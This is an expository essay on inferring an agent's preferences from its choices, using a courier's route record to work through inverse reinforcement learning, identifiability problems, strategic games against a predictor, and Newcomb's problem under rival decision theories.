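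"Nearly indifferent" also means only that the gap is small compared with the noise, because choices reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise. (Many papers instead multiply the gap by the inverse of the noise parameter, so choices identify only the product.) Observing more mornings doesn't help, because doubling every value and the noise parameter together doesn't change anything the predictor can observe. This doesn't affect forecasts as long as the noise stays the same. But if the courier was tired on the recorded mornings and now chooses with half the noise, a gap of 0.4 implies that the probability that she chooses the bridge is 0.69 instead of 0.60.

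### The maximum-entropy method

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed a different method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for records of real driving, which are noisy and full of imperfect choices. It finds the most even probability distribution over whole routes that reproduces certain averages in the record, such as the average driving time and the average toll. Contradictory trips need no special treatment because each one only shifts the averages. If the method has to match the courier's 60 percent share of bridge trips, it gives a value gap of 0.405 and a forecast of 0.60. This forecast is a single best estimate, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from having only ten mornings of data.

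The two methods can disagree when one branch divides again. Suppose that the courier can choose between two streets after the tunnel, and that all three complete routes are worth the same to her. The maximum-entropy method gives each route, including the bridge, a probability of 1/3. The step-by-step logit rule gives the bridge 1/2, because at the junction she has two equally good options. If she instead takes the bridge on 60 percent of trips, the step-by-step rule implies a value gap of 0.405 between the bridge and either tunnel route, while the maximum-entropy method implies a gap of about 1.10. The inferred preference therefore depends on whether the noise affects each turn or the choice of a whole route.

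### When preferences forecast better than counts

Suppose the bridge toll is $2 and the bridge was five minutes quicker than the tunnel on the ten recorded mornings. From those mornings alone, the predictor can't tell whether the courier cares a lot about both time and money or only a little about either. But suppose she also has a long record of mornings when the bridge was ten minutes quicker, and that she took it on 90 percent of them. If m is the value of a minute to her and d the value of a dollar, and if her true rate on the first kind of morning is 60 percent, then

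5m − 2d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

10m − 2d = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197

The solution is m = 0.36 and d = 0.69, so a minute is worth about 52 cents to her. These two numbers allow forecasts for conditions she has never faced:

- *New payoffs.* If the toll rises to $4 and the bridge is five minutes quicker, the value gap is −0.98 and the probability of the bridge falls to 0.27. A count of her old choices would still give about 0.6.
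- *New options.* Suppose a ferry opens that costs $1 and is three minutes quicker than the tunnel, while the bridge is as it was on the ten mornings. The forecast is 0.38 for the bridge, 0.37 for the ferry and 0.25 for the tunnel.
- *Few observations.* At another junction, a toll road saves eight minutes for $1. The forecast for her first visit is already 0.90. The rule of succession starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.90 only after she has taken the toll road eight times in a row.

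The ferry forecast is the least reliable of these, because it depends on the logit rule's assumption that a new option takes trips from the old ones in proportion to their shares. If the courier takes the bridge because she likes looking at the river, the ferry will mostly replace bridge trips.

Counting how often the courier made each choice is hard to beat when the condition is unchanged and the record is long. If her choice probability is stable, the frequencies approach it whatever produces her choices. A longer record doesn't remove the error that a false assumption causes in a reward model. For example, the two equations assume that every extra dollar bothers her equally, which may not be true.

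### One agent with several reward functions

Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that anyone looking for one reward function to explain a whole record has to consider very complicated ones. They propose dividing the observations into groups and giving each group its own, much simpler reward function.

This suits a courier whose priorities change from day to day. Suppose she has urgent parcels on 60 percent of mornings. On those mornings she values the bridge 3 more than the tunnel, and on the others she values it 3 less. She takes the bridge 59 percent of the time, so her choices in a single condition look just like those of a nearly indifferent courier. But if roadworks lower the value of the bridge by 0.5, she still takes it on 57 percent of mornings.

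Her other choices on the same day can reveal the difference. Suppose she meets a second choice between a fast toll road and a slow free one, with the same value gap as at the river. If she has two reward functions and took the bridge, she will take the toll road 92 percent of the time. If she has one reward function and is nearly indifferent, she will take the toll road about 59 percent of the time, whatever she chose at the river.

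A predictor can fit any record of choices by adding enough reward functions. If it used a separate one for each of the ten mornings, it would fit the record perfectly but learn nothing about the eleventh. The method therefore needs a prior that favours a small number of groups, or a check on held-out mornings.

### Reversals with a pattern

All of these calculations treat departures from the best action as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people often depart from it systematically, because they hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. A model that assumes random errors can then get their preferences wrong. For example, it will treat someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit as someone who simply wants to smoke.

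Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to preferring the $100 when day 30 arrives.

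The same reversal can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a donut shop is worth 6, again with k = 1 and with delays in steps. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the café has the higher discounted value, 10/6 (1.67) compared with 6/4 (1.50). Two steps later, the shop is one step away and the café three, so the shop has the higher value, 6/2 (3) compared with 10/4 (2.5).

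A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change, so it sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A predictor using a noise model would interpret a record containing both outcomes as indecision. With a model of temptation, it can forecast donuts on routes that pass close to the shop and the café on routes that don't.

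The program by Evans and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise are, given the observed path. In one test, an agent went to the donut shop in two episodes out of three and took the long way round to the café in the other. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. Under a model that leaves out temptation, the inferred preference is for donuts and the café visit has to be treated as noise, so forecasts of later choices are close to even.

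#### The comparison with human judgments

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgments in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 subjects, in two groups, saw either the naive path or the sophisticated one, after two episodes in which the agent had gone straight to the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive path and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one.
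- In the second, 31 subjects explained the naive path in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one, with no earlier episodes to go by. They favoured explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over temptation. For example, some suggested that the agent didn't know about a nearer donut shop. The program and the subjects agreed on which three types of explanation scored highest.
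- In the third, 50 subjects saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 54 percent of them concluded that the agent preferred the café.

The third result is weaker evidence than its closeness to the program's 59 percent suggests. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, wide enough to include an even split. If each subject gave one answer, the usual 95 percent margin would be about 14 points. The result does show that many people don't simply assume an agent prefers whatever it chooses most often. None of the experiments could show whether the subjects were right, since the agent was a drawing with no preferences.

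The second experiment matters most for forecasting, because different explanations of the same path lead to different forecasts. An agent who didn't know about the nearer donut shop will go there after learning of it. An agent who gave in to temptation will stop at the farther shop again whenever the route to the café passes it. An agent who prefers the farther shop's donuts will walk straight to it.

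#### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study false beliefs in a related setting, where people compare short stretches of a robot's behaviour and pick the better one. They model a person as scoring each stretch by the reward within it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. In one example, the robot is looking for treasure to its right, and the person prefers to see it go left because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back in on the right. If we assumed the person's beliefs were correct, we would infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead attribute the choice to the mistaken estimate.

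They prove that, if the person's choices meet two consistency conditions, the reward function recovered in this way matches the person's real goals even when their beliefs are false. A predictor needs to know the person's beliefs to forecast their next choice, and their goals to forecast what they will do after discovering the mistake.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reward

A predictor using a model like that of Evans and colleagues has to decide in advance which biases to include. Inferring the biases and the reward together would avoid this, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

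Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The first step of their argument is that any reward function fits this behaviour. This is almost trivial because they place no limit on what the planner can be, so it could be a rule that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function.

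The second step uses an anti-rational planner, −p, which behaves with −R exactly as p does with R, for any reward function R. Suppose one courier values the bridge 0.405 more than the tunnel and usually takes the route she prefers. Another values the tunnel 0.405 more and usually takes the route she likes less. Both take the bridge 60 percent of the time. They also respond in the same way to roadworks if all of the second courier's rewards are the reverse of the first's, so that she enjoys delays.

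Simplicity gives little reason to reject the second description, even if it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few characters, so the two couriers have almost equally simple descriptions. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that just contains the behaviour. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

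Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the true explanation is more complicated than these useless ones, because it has to specify every human bias precisely. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. They offer this only as a conjecture, and the argument from reversal doesn't depend on it.

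#### Assumptions that break the tie

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Their results apply to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. This is a gap in the proof, but it is of little practical help, because someone would have to know the true explanation to build such a language.

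A better reply is that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, that delays are unpleasant, is enough to tell the two couriers apart. Given that assumption, the predictor should expect roadworks that lower the value of the bridge by 0.5 to reduce the first courier's share of bridge trips to 48 percent. The second courier is drawn to what she dislikes, so her share should rise to 71 percent.

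How an agent reaches a decision is also evidence of its preferences. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is acting very confident. She may want to win his money and stay in because her cards are strong, or she may want him to win and stay in because he seems confident. Her move fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is true. If the agent is a computer program, a predictor may be able to inspect those steps, but someone still has to work out what the program's variables stand for.

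### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its true rewards in some of the tasks.

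Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of agent: optimal, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would lead, and underconfident about it. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 examples of behaviour. To score each method, they calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

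Averaged over all twelve agents, the method given some true rewards earned 89.5 percent of the maximum reward, and the one that started from an optimal planner earned 86.4 percent. The same network earned 79.7 percent under an assumption of ordinary logit noise and 67.0 percent under an assumption of an optimal agent. The advantage was largest for agents subject to both noise and temptation. For the noisy naive agent, the method given some true rewards earned 98.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent under the logit-noise assumption.

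The network was also a crude planner, and the resulting losses were often larger than the gains from learning the biases. For an optimal agent, exact calculation with a nearly correct model earned 98.1 percent, while the two learning methods earned between 86 and 89 percent. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining known human biases with learning from data. Their agents were much simpler than people, and their study used far more examples than anyone is likely to collect about one courier.

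### When the model is slightly wrong

Even with good assumptions, no model of human behaviour is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how much error this can cause in the inferred rewards. Their measure of error is 0 if the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if the order is exactly reversed.

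A wrong noise parameter does no harm on this measure because it changes the scale of the rewards but not the order of the policies. This fits the earlier finding that the scale can't be inferred from choices. A wrong discount rate is much more serious because, however close it is to the true rate, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, where the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

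Large rewards can cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a courier is indifferent to visiting a bakery. A predictor who assumes a discount rate of 0.98 could explain her indifference with a reward of 980 for going in and −1,000 for leaving one step later, which counts as −980 at that rate. If her true rate is 0.99, the later reward counts as −990, so each visit appears to be worth −10 to her. The error would grow with the size of the rewards.

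It's fair to object that nobody values a bakery in this way. Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, not what usually happens, and they accept that ruling out such reward functions might avoid some of the problems. It is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true reward function. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced those errors.

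A third result is that small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when the record is short, can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. This applies to any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the rewards. Skalse and Abate note that their proof shows this only for rewards very close to zero, and they expect such cases to be unlikely.

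The courier's nearly even record doesn't show which route she prefers. A true bridge probability of 0.51 would imply that she prefers the bridge, and 0.49 that she prefers the tunnel, but ten mornings are too few to tell these apart. Confusing them changes the forecast by only two percentage points. The mistake may not matter much to her either, if she is almost indifferent. But she may care a great deal and choose carelessly. Her record can't rule this out, because her choices reveal only the ratio of the difference in value between the routes to the noise in her choices.

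### Forecasting the agent and serving the agent

A forecaster can use any reward function that predicts the courier's choices correctly, but someone who wants to help her needs the one she actually has. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a problem only for the helper, because it assumes perfect forecasts. A navigation program that acted on the reversed rewards would send her down the route she likes less, even though those rewards predict her behaviour perfectly. Likewise, a forecaster can correctly expect the smoker to smoke tomorrow, but a helper would be wrong to conclude that the smoker wants more cigarettes.

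Shah and colleagues found a striking example of this difference in another test, where they rearranged the walls of the grid, left the rewards alone, and then measured how well each method predicted an agent's moves. The table gives their results for the optimal agent, in percent.

| Method | Maximum reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 87.3 | 61.3 |
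| Network, assumes logit noise | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network, knows some true rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network, starts from an optimal planner | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network, starts with no assumption about rationality | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact calculation | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The network that started with no assumption about rationality predicted the agent's moves best, although the rewards it inferred were almost useless for working out what the agent wanted. The exact calculation inferred the rewards most accurately but was the worst at predicting moves. Many squares have more than one optimal move, which lowers every method's prediction score, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

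The main reason for inferring an agent's rewards is to forecast its behavior in new conditions. According to Skalse and Abate, however, the ambiguity that remains under the usual noise models can make those forecasts wrong, although it does no harm while the environment stays the same.

Suppose the tunnel is jammed on one morning in five. The courier may dislike the tunnel itself, which lowers the value of every tunnel trip to her by 1, or she may dislike only the jams, which lower the value of a jammed trip by 5. Either way, the average reduction is 1, and with a suitable value for the bridge, both explanations give a 0.60 probability that she takes the bridge. If jams become three times as common, that probability stays at 0.60 under the first explanation and rises to 0.92 under the second. If she always has to choose before she knows whether the tunnel is jammed, no record of her choices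 from before the change can distinguish the two explanations, however long it is. But if she took the bridge on the first seven mornings after the change, the odds in favor of the second explanation would rise by a factor of about 20.

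## Agents that expect to be predicted

In the forecasts so far, the courier ignores the predictor. If she knows that someone is trying to predict her route, and cares whether they succeed, the forecast becomes one of her reasons for choosing one route over another.

### Matching pennies

Suppose an inspector wants to stop the courier but can wait at only one crossing. Each morning, they choose their crossings at the same time. If they choose the same one, she pays him $1, and otherwise he pays her $1, so the inspector is a predictor who earns money when he is right. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*, after a version in which two players each lay down a coin and one wins if the sides match.

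If the courier takes the bridge with probability p, waiting at the bridge earns the inspector an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars, and waiting at the tunnel earns him 1 − 2p. When p is above one half, he should always wait at the bridge. But then she should always take the tunnel, which would send him to the tunnel, and so on. The chase ends only if both of them split their mornings evenly and at random. This pair of policies is a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, because at least one player chooses at random and neither can gain by changing policy alone.

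When p is exactly one half, both of the inspector's options earn him zero. In the long run, he will catch her on half the mornings whether he always waits at the bridge, tosses a coin, follows the most elaborate model of her past choices, or even tries to miss her.

An even split in a game like this is weak evidence of what the courier likes. Suppose the view from the bridge is worth $1 to her. Her equilibrium policy is still an even split, because any other split would make one crossing a better place for the inspector to wait. His policy changes instead. If he waits at the bridge with probability q, the bridge is worth 2 − 2q to her and the tunnel 2q − 1, and these are equal when q is 0.75. A predictor who applied the logit rule to her record without knowing about the inspector would conclude that she had no preference between the routes.

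### Exploiting a lopsided record

A courier who takes the bridge on 60 percent of mornings is not playing the equilibrium. The inspector does best by always waiting at the bridge, which catches her 60 percent of the time. Copying her frequencies by waiting there on a random 60 percent of mornings would catch her only 52 percent of the time.

His advantage lasts until she notices. She can then take the tunnel every morning, and he will never catch her. As a compromise, he can favour the bridge without always waiting there. The table gives the percentage of mornings on which he catches her.

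| Mornings he waits at the bridge | While she keeps to 60/40 | After she switches to the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 75% | 55% | 25% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% |

For each percentage point he gains against her present habit, he risks losing five if she works out what he is doing. Methods of *safe exploitation* limit this risk. In the strictest form, a player risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes, so his average result never falls below what the equilibrium policy guarantees. In matching pennies, neither of the courier's routes is a mistake against an even mix, so she never gives anything away, and a strictly safe inspector would have to keep to the even mix forever. Poker allows more safe exploitation because some moves lose money even against an equilibrium player.

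A less strict inspector could exploit her habit and watch for a change. While she keeps the habit, he catches her 0.1 more times per morning by always waiting at the bridge than by using the even mix. Once she switches to the tunnel, he catches her 0.5 fewer times per morning. If he returns to the even mix after five misses in a row, he loses 2.5 catches to her switch, which take 25 mornings of exploiting her habit to gain. Any particular stretch of five mornings would rarely mislead him, since a courier who still takes the bridge 60 percent of the time has only a 1 percent chance of being missed on all five. But she may have built up the lopsided record as bait, in which case he should expect her to switch as soon as he starts relying on it.

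### When both sides are noisy

The equilibrium calculation assumes that neither player makes errors. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both players choose noisily, and each responds to the other's actual, noisy policy. The usual version gives both of them the logit rule. For the courier who enjoys the view, with noise parameter s in dollars, two equations have to hold at once:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3 − 4q)/s))

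q = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 2)/s))

Here 3 − 4q is how much more the bridge is worth to her than the tunnel, given how often he waits at the bridge, and 4p − 2 is how much more the bridge is worth to him. The solution is p = 0.60 and q = 0.55 when s is 2, and p = 0.55 and q = 0.74 when s is 0.2. As the noise disappears, the solution approaches the ordinary equilibrium of p = 0.50 and q = 0.75.

A courier can therefore keep taking the bridge 60 percent of the time against an inspector who is trying to catch her, as long as his choices are too noisy for him to take full advantage. This also requires that she care about the view, since otherwise the model's solution would be an even split at every level of noise. To use the model, a predictor needs to estimate the noise as well as the payoffs, and can then add the model to a list of candidate rules.

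People also mix in games for reasons other than hiding their choice. Many subjects in the *Stable Randomization* experiments mixed both in games and in their bets, so some of the mixing in games may come from the same taste or habit as the mixing in bets.

### How well people imitate a coin

To be unpredictable, the courier must split her choices evenly between bridge and tunnel and make each one independently of the earlier ones. If she strictly alternates, her record is even, but an inspector who spots the pattern will catch her every morning. People are not good at choosing independently of their earlier choices.

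Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people recruited online to imitate a fair coin by producing strings of eight heads or tails. Subjects had 30 seconds for each string, to discourage them from tossing a real coin. The researchers told them they would be paid only if a program could not confidently identify their strings as human-made. Some subjects made little effort, so the researchers dropped the 167 who had repeated any string more than five times. That left 21,975 strings from 471 people.

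The subjects switched between heads and tails slightly more often than a fair coin would, on 52.68 percent of flips. Their choices also depended on more than the last flip. After tails, heads, tails, they chose heads 60 percent of the time. After three tails in a row, they chose heads only 52 percent of the time, so a predictor who expected them to break the streak would have done little better than chance. In an older experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people chose heads after three tails 70 percent of the time.

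The main task was to forecast the eighth flip from the first seven. Each forecast was a probability of heads, and its error was the square of its distance from the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Kleinberg and colleagues tested two behavioural models:

- In the first, people act as if they were drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes another head less likely until the urn is refilled.
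- In the second, each flip leans against all the earlier ones, and the most recent usually count most.

The average errors of these models were 0.2494 and 0.2492. Both look hopeless beside a perfect score of zero, but nobody could achieve zero from seven earlier flips. To find out what was achievable, Kleinberg and colleagues used a *lookup table*. For each of the 128 possible openings of seven flips, it records how often heads came next in one part of the data, and uses that frequency to forecast the rest. Given enough data, no method that sees only the earlier flips can beat it. Its error was 0.2439, so the better model had achieved

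(0.25 − 0.2492)/(0.25 − 0.2439) = 0.13

or 13 percent of the possible improvement. In a second task, telling human strings from computer-generated ones, the better model achieved 15 percent. These percentages are rough. The second model's error in the forecasting task varied by about 0.0007 between test sets, almost as much as its whole improvement of 0.0008.

Psychologists already knew most of the relevant features, such as the number of heads and the lengths of runs. Kleinberg and colleagues gave those features to a decision tree, a program that learns a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and it achieved 93 percent of the possible improvement in the forecasting task. Even a tree with two splits achieved 38 percent. The behavioural models had failed mainly because they combined the features badly.

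The human strings were easy to tell from coin tosses in bulk, but hard to predict one flip at a time. With an error of 0.2439, the best forecasts were typically about 0.08 away from one half, so a player who used them to guess the next flip would be right at most 58 percent of the time. The inspector would also need about 1,400 choices to distinguish a switching rate of 52.68 percent from an even one with reasonable confidence, and he has seen ten. He may do better with a long record of one courier, because the table pools everyone's strings, which averages away personal habits.

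### Newcomb's problem

The courier wants the inspector to be wrong whichever route she takes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants the predictor to expect it to take only one box, and would gain a little more by then taking both.

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The courier can take either the opaque box alone (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would two-box. She knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

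The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's, and introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). He observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, says Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

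Most discussions leave out the agent's past. Suppose the courier has faced this choice ten times, and took only the opaque box six times and both boxes four times.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong number

*Evidential decision theory* rates each action by the average outcome to expect given that the agent does it. If the predictor is right with probability a whichever choice she makes, the two actions are worth

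one box: 1,000,000a

both boxes: 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a

Taking one box is worth more than taking both when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the case of 90 percent accuracy, where taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

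The calculation requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both choices. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a version with a 60 percent reliable predictor and states that the predictor's reliability does not depend on what people choose. An overall success rate of 60 percent would not be enough, because a predictor who always forecasts one box would have been right about the courier six times out of ten without knowing anything about when she makes each choice.

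The useful quantities are the chance of a one-box forecast when she takes one box, h, and the chance of the same forecast when she takes both, f. One box is then worth 1,000,000h and both are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000f, so the evidence favours one box only when

h − f > 0.001

The table applies this rule to four predictors. It assumes that the courier takes one box 60 percent of the time.

| Predictor | Right overall | h | f | Value of one box | Value of both |
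|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts one box | 60% | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Forecasts one box on a random 60% of occasions | 52% | 0.6 | 0.6 | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| Right 60% of the time about either choice | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| Seldom forecasts one box, but more often when she will take it | 48% | 0.2 | 0.1 | $200,000 | $101,000 |

The constant predictor and the evenly accurate one have the same success rate, but evidential decision theory recommends opposite choices in the two cases. The last predictor is wrong more often than right, but it still gives her a reason to take one box because its predictions vary with her choice.

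Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, argues that if a computer's model of the agent is wrong 8 percent of the time, the rational choice is the same whether random voltage changes or the crudeness of the model cause the errors. He overlooks that the cause of the errors can affect how closely the forecast is correlated with the choice. With random faults, the correlation would normally remain strong. But a very crude model could also be right 92 percent of the time by always forecasting one box for someone who takes one box 92 percent of the time, and it would then give that person no evidential reason to take one box.

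The case for taking one box returns if the predictor can tell the courier's branches apart. Suppose she takes one box 90 percent of the time in a one-box mode and 10 percent of the time in a two-box mode. If she is in the one-box mode on 62.5 percent of occasions, she takes one box 60 percent of the time overall. A predictor that can see her mode and forecasts the likelier choice in it has h = 0.94 and f = 0.16. Taking one box is then worth about $938,000, and taking both is worth about $157,000.

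### Choosers who randomize

In Nozick's original version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will consciously randomize, for example by flipping a coin. If it correctly predicts a coin flip, the agent gets nothing by taking only the opaque box and $1,000 by taking both, an average of $500.

Without this stipulation, it is unclear what happens when the predictor can foresee the coin toss but not the result. Depending on the rule, randomizing could be the best policy. If the predictor filled the box whenever taking one box was the more likely choice, a courier who took one box with probability 0.51 would always find the million and would collect the extra $1,000 49 percent of the time. She would average $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 if she always took one box.

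The stipulation covers only people who randomize on purpose. If the courier's record is mixed because her mood or reasoning changes between occasions, the ordinary rule applies and the predictor has to forecast what she will do today. Two couriers with the same six-to-four record can therefore face different boxes, and the predictor needs to know how each of them decides, which the totals don't show.

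Leslie tells the story without the stipulation. His narrator has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. Leslie acknowledges that such predictions would be extraordinarily hard in practice, because trivial events nearby could influence an attempt to choose at random, and the predictor's computer would have to model all of them.

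### The causal answer

Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an option by what choosing it would cause (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Taking both boxes gives the courier $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains, so by this theory she should take both.

A mixed record seems to count heavily against this advice. If the predictor was right on all ten occasions, she received $1,000,000 on each of the six when she took one box and $1,000 on each of the other four. A causal decision theorist can reply that this compares occasions when the box was full with occasions when it was empty. On the six occasions when it was full, taking both boxes would have brought her $1,001,000, and on the other four, taking one would have brought her nothing. Gallow points out that for a causal theorist it doesn't matter whether the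 choice is predictable.

Causal decision theory has different implications if the courier will face the boxes again and the predictor works from her record. Suppose the predictor uses the rule of succession to estimate the probability that she will take one box, now 7/12, and fills the box with that probability. The probability next time will be 8/13 if she takes one box today and 7/13 if she takes both. Taking one box therefore costs her $1,000 today but raises her expected winnings by about $77,000 on the next occasion alone. A causal theorist will take one box in every round except the last, when she will take both. A predictor that knows this should not extrapolate her record to the last round.

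Gallow describes another case that is closer to matching pennies and more awkward for the theory. The agent must drink from one of two vials, and a 60 percent reliable predictor has poisoned the one it expected the agent to choose. For a tiny fee, the agent can choose by flipping a coin, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. If it predicted that the agent would use the coin, it poisoned a vial at random. Agents who use the coin have a 50 percent chance of survival, compared with 40 percent for those who choose for themselves.

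Evidential decision theory recommends paying for the coin, while causal decision theory recommends against it. The philosopher James Joyce defends the causal verdict. He argues that the agent should deliberate until it thinks it is equally likely to choose each vial. Each vial then seems equally likely to hold the poison, so the coin offers no advantage and the agent should just pick a vial. Gallow objects that the pick is still 60 percent likely to be fatal. Joyce accepts that someone choosing between the coin and picking a vial later should pay for the coin, and Gallow sees no good reason to treat an immediate pick differently.

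### The evidential answer

The strongest evidential argument from a mixed record is that the same person made all the choices. When different people choose, those who take one box may differ in character from those who take both, and the predictor may be recognizing that difference. But a fixed character can't explain why the box was full when the courier took one and empty when she took both.

If the predictor was right on all ten occasions, the rule of succession gives h = 7/8 and f = 1/6. One box is then worth $875,000 and both are worth about $168,000. The estimates are uncertain, but the gap between h and f is hundreds of times larger than the 0.001 she needs.

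This reasoning may fail if the courier knows as much about herself as the predictor does. In the example with two modes, suppose she can tell that she is in her one-box mode. The predictor always forecasts one box in that mode, so the million is there whatever she does, and she should take both boxes even according to evidential decision theory. Huttegger calls her knowledge of her mode a "tickle", a signal that already gives her all the information about the box that her choice would. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a thoughtful agent always has such a signal, because her own beliefs and desires produce her choice and she can examine them.

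Brian Skyrms found a difficulty with this defence when he modelled deliberation step by step. In his model, the agent moves towards whichever choice currently looks better, and her choice provides less evidence about the box as she becomes more certain of what she will do. If she starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes, she ends up taking both. From most other starting points, she moves towards taking one box until the remaining evidence is worth exactly $1,000, then stays there, almost certain of taking one box.

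This indecision could produce a mixed record, but probably not the courier's. She gets stuck when h − f has shrunk to 0.001. If h − f is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes, and equals 0.8 when p is 0.5, she gets stuck at a p of about 0.0003. She would then take both boxes about three times in 10,000.

Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop there. As long as her choice is evidence about the box, she can learn more by examining her own inclinations, even if the two options currently look equally good. In his model, she continues until her choice is no longer evidence about the box, and then takes both boxes. He accepts that the two theories still disagree if the agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly. A courier who has wavered ten times may have reason to expect such imperfection in herself.

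### The policy answer

A third position, logical or functional decision theory, treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure. A predictor who models the courier well has to work out what that procedure does, so when the courier settles its output, she also settles the forecast. The reference article *Newcomb's Problem* notes that supporters of this view dispute both the usual framing of the problem as a contest between causal and evidential decision theory and the common conclusion that the causal theory is right.

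For a courier who mixes, the question is then which probability of one-boxing to adopt. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, considers a predictor who forecasts one box with the same probability p with which the agent will take it. If the forecast and the choice are otherwise independent, the average payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

dollars. A courier with p = 0.6 earns an average of $600,400, compared with $1,000,000 if she always takes one box. Each percentage point of two-boxing costs her $9,990.

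Aaronson remarks that randomizing does not resolve the paradox, and this case still divides the three positions. If the courier treats the forecast probability of 0.6 as settled, her choice today gives no evidence about what is in the box, so the causal and evidential theories both recommend taking both boxes. The policy view does not treat the 0.6 as settled, since a different policy would have led to a different forecast, so it recommends taking one box.

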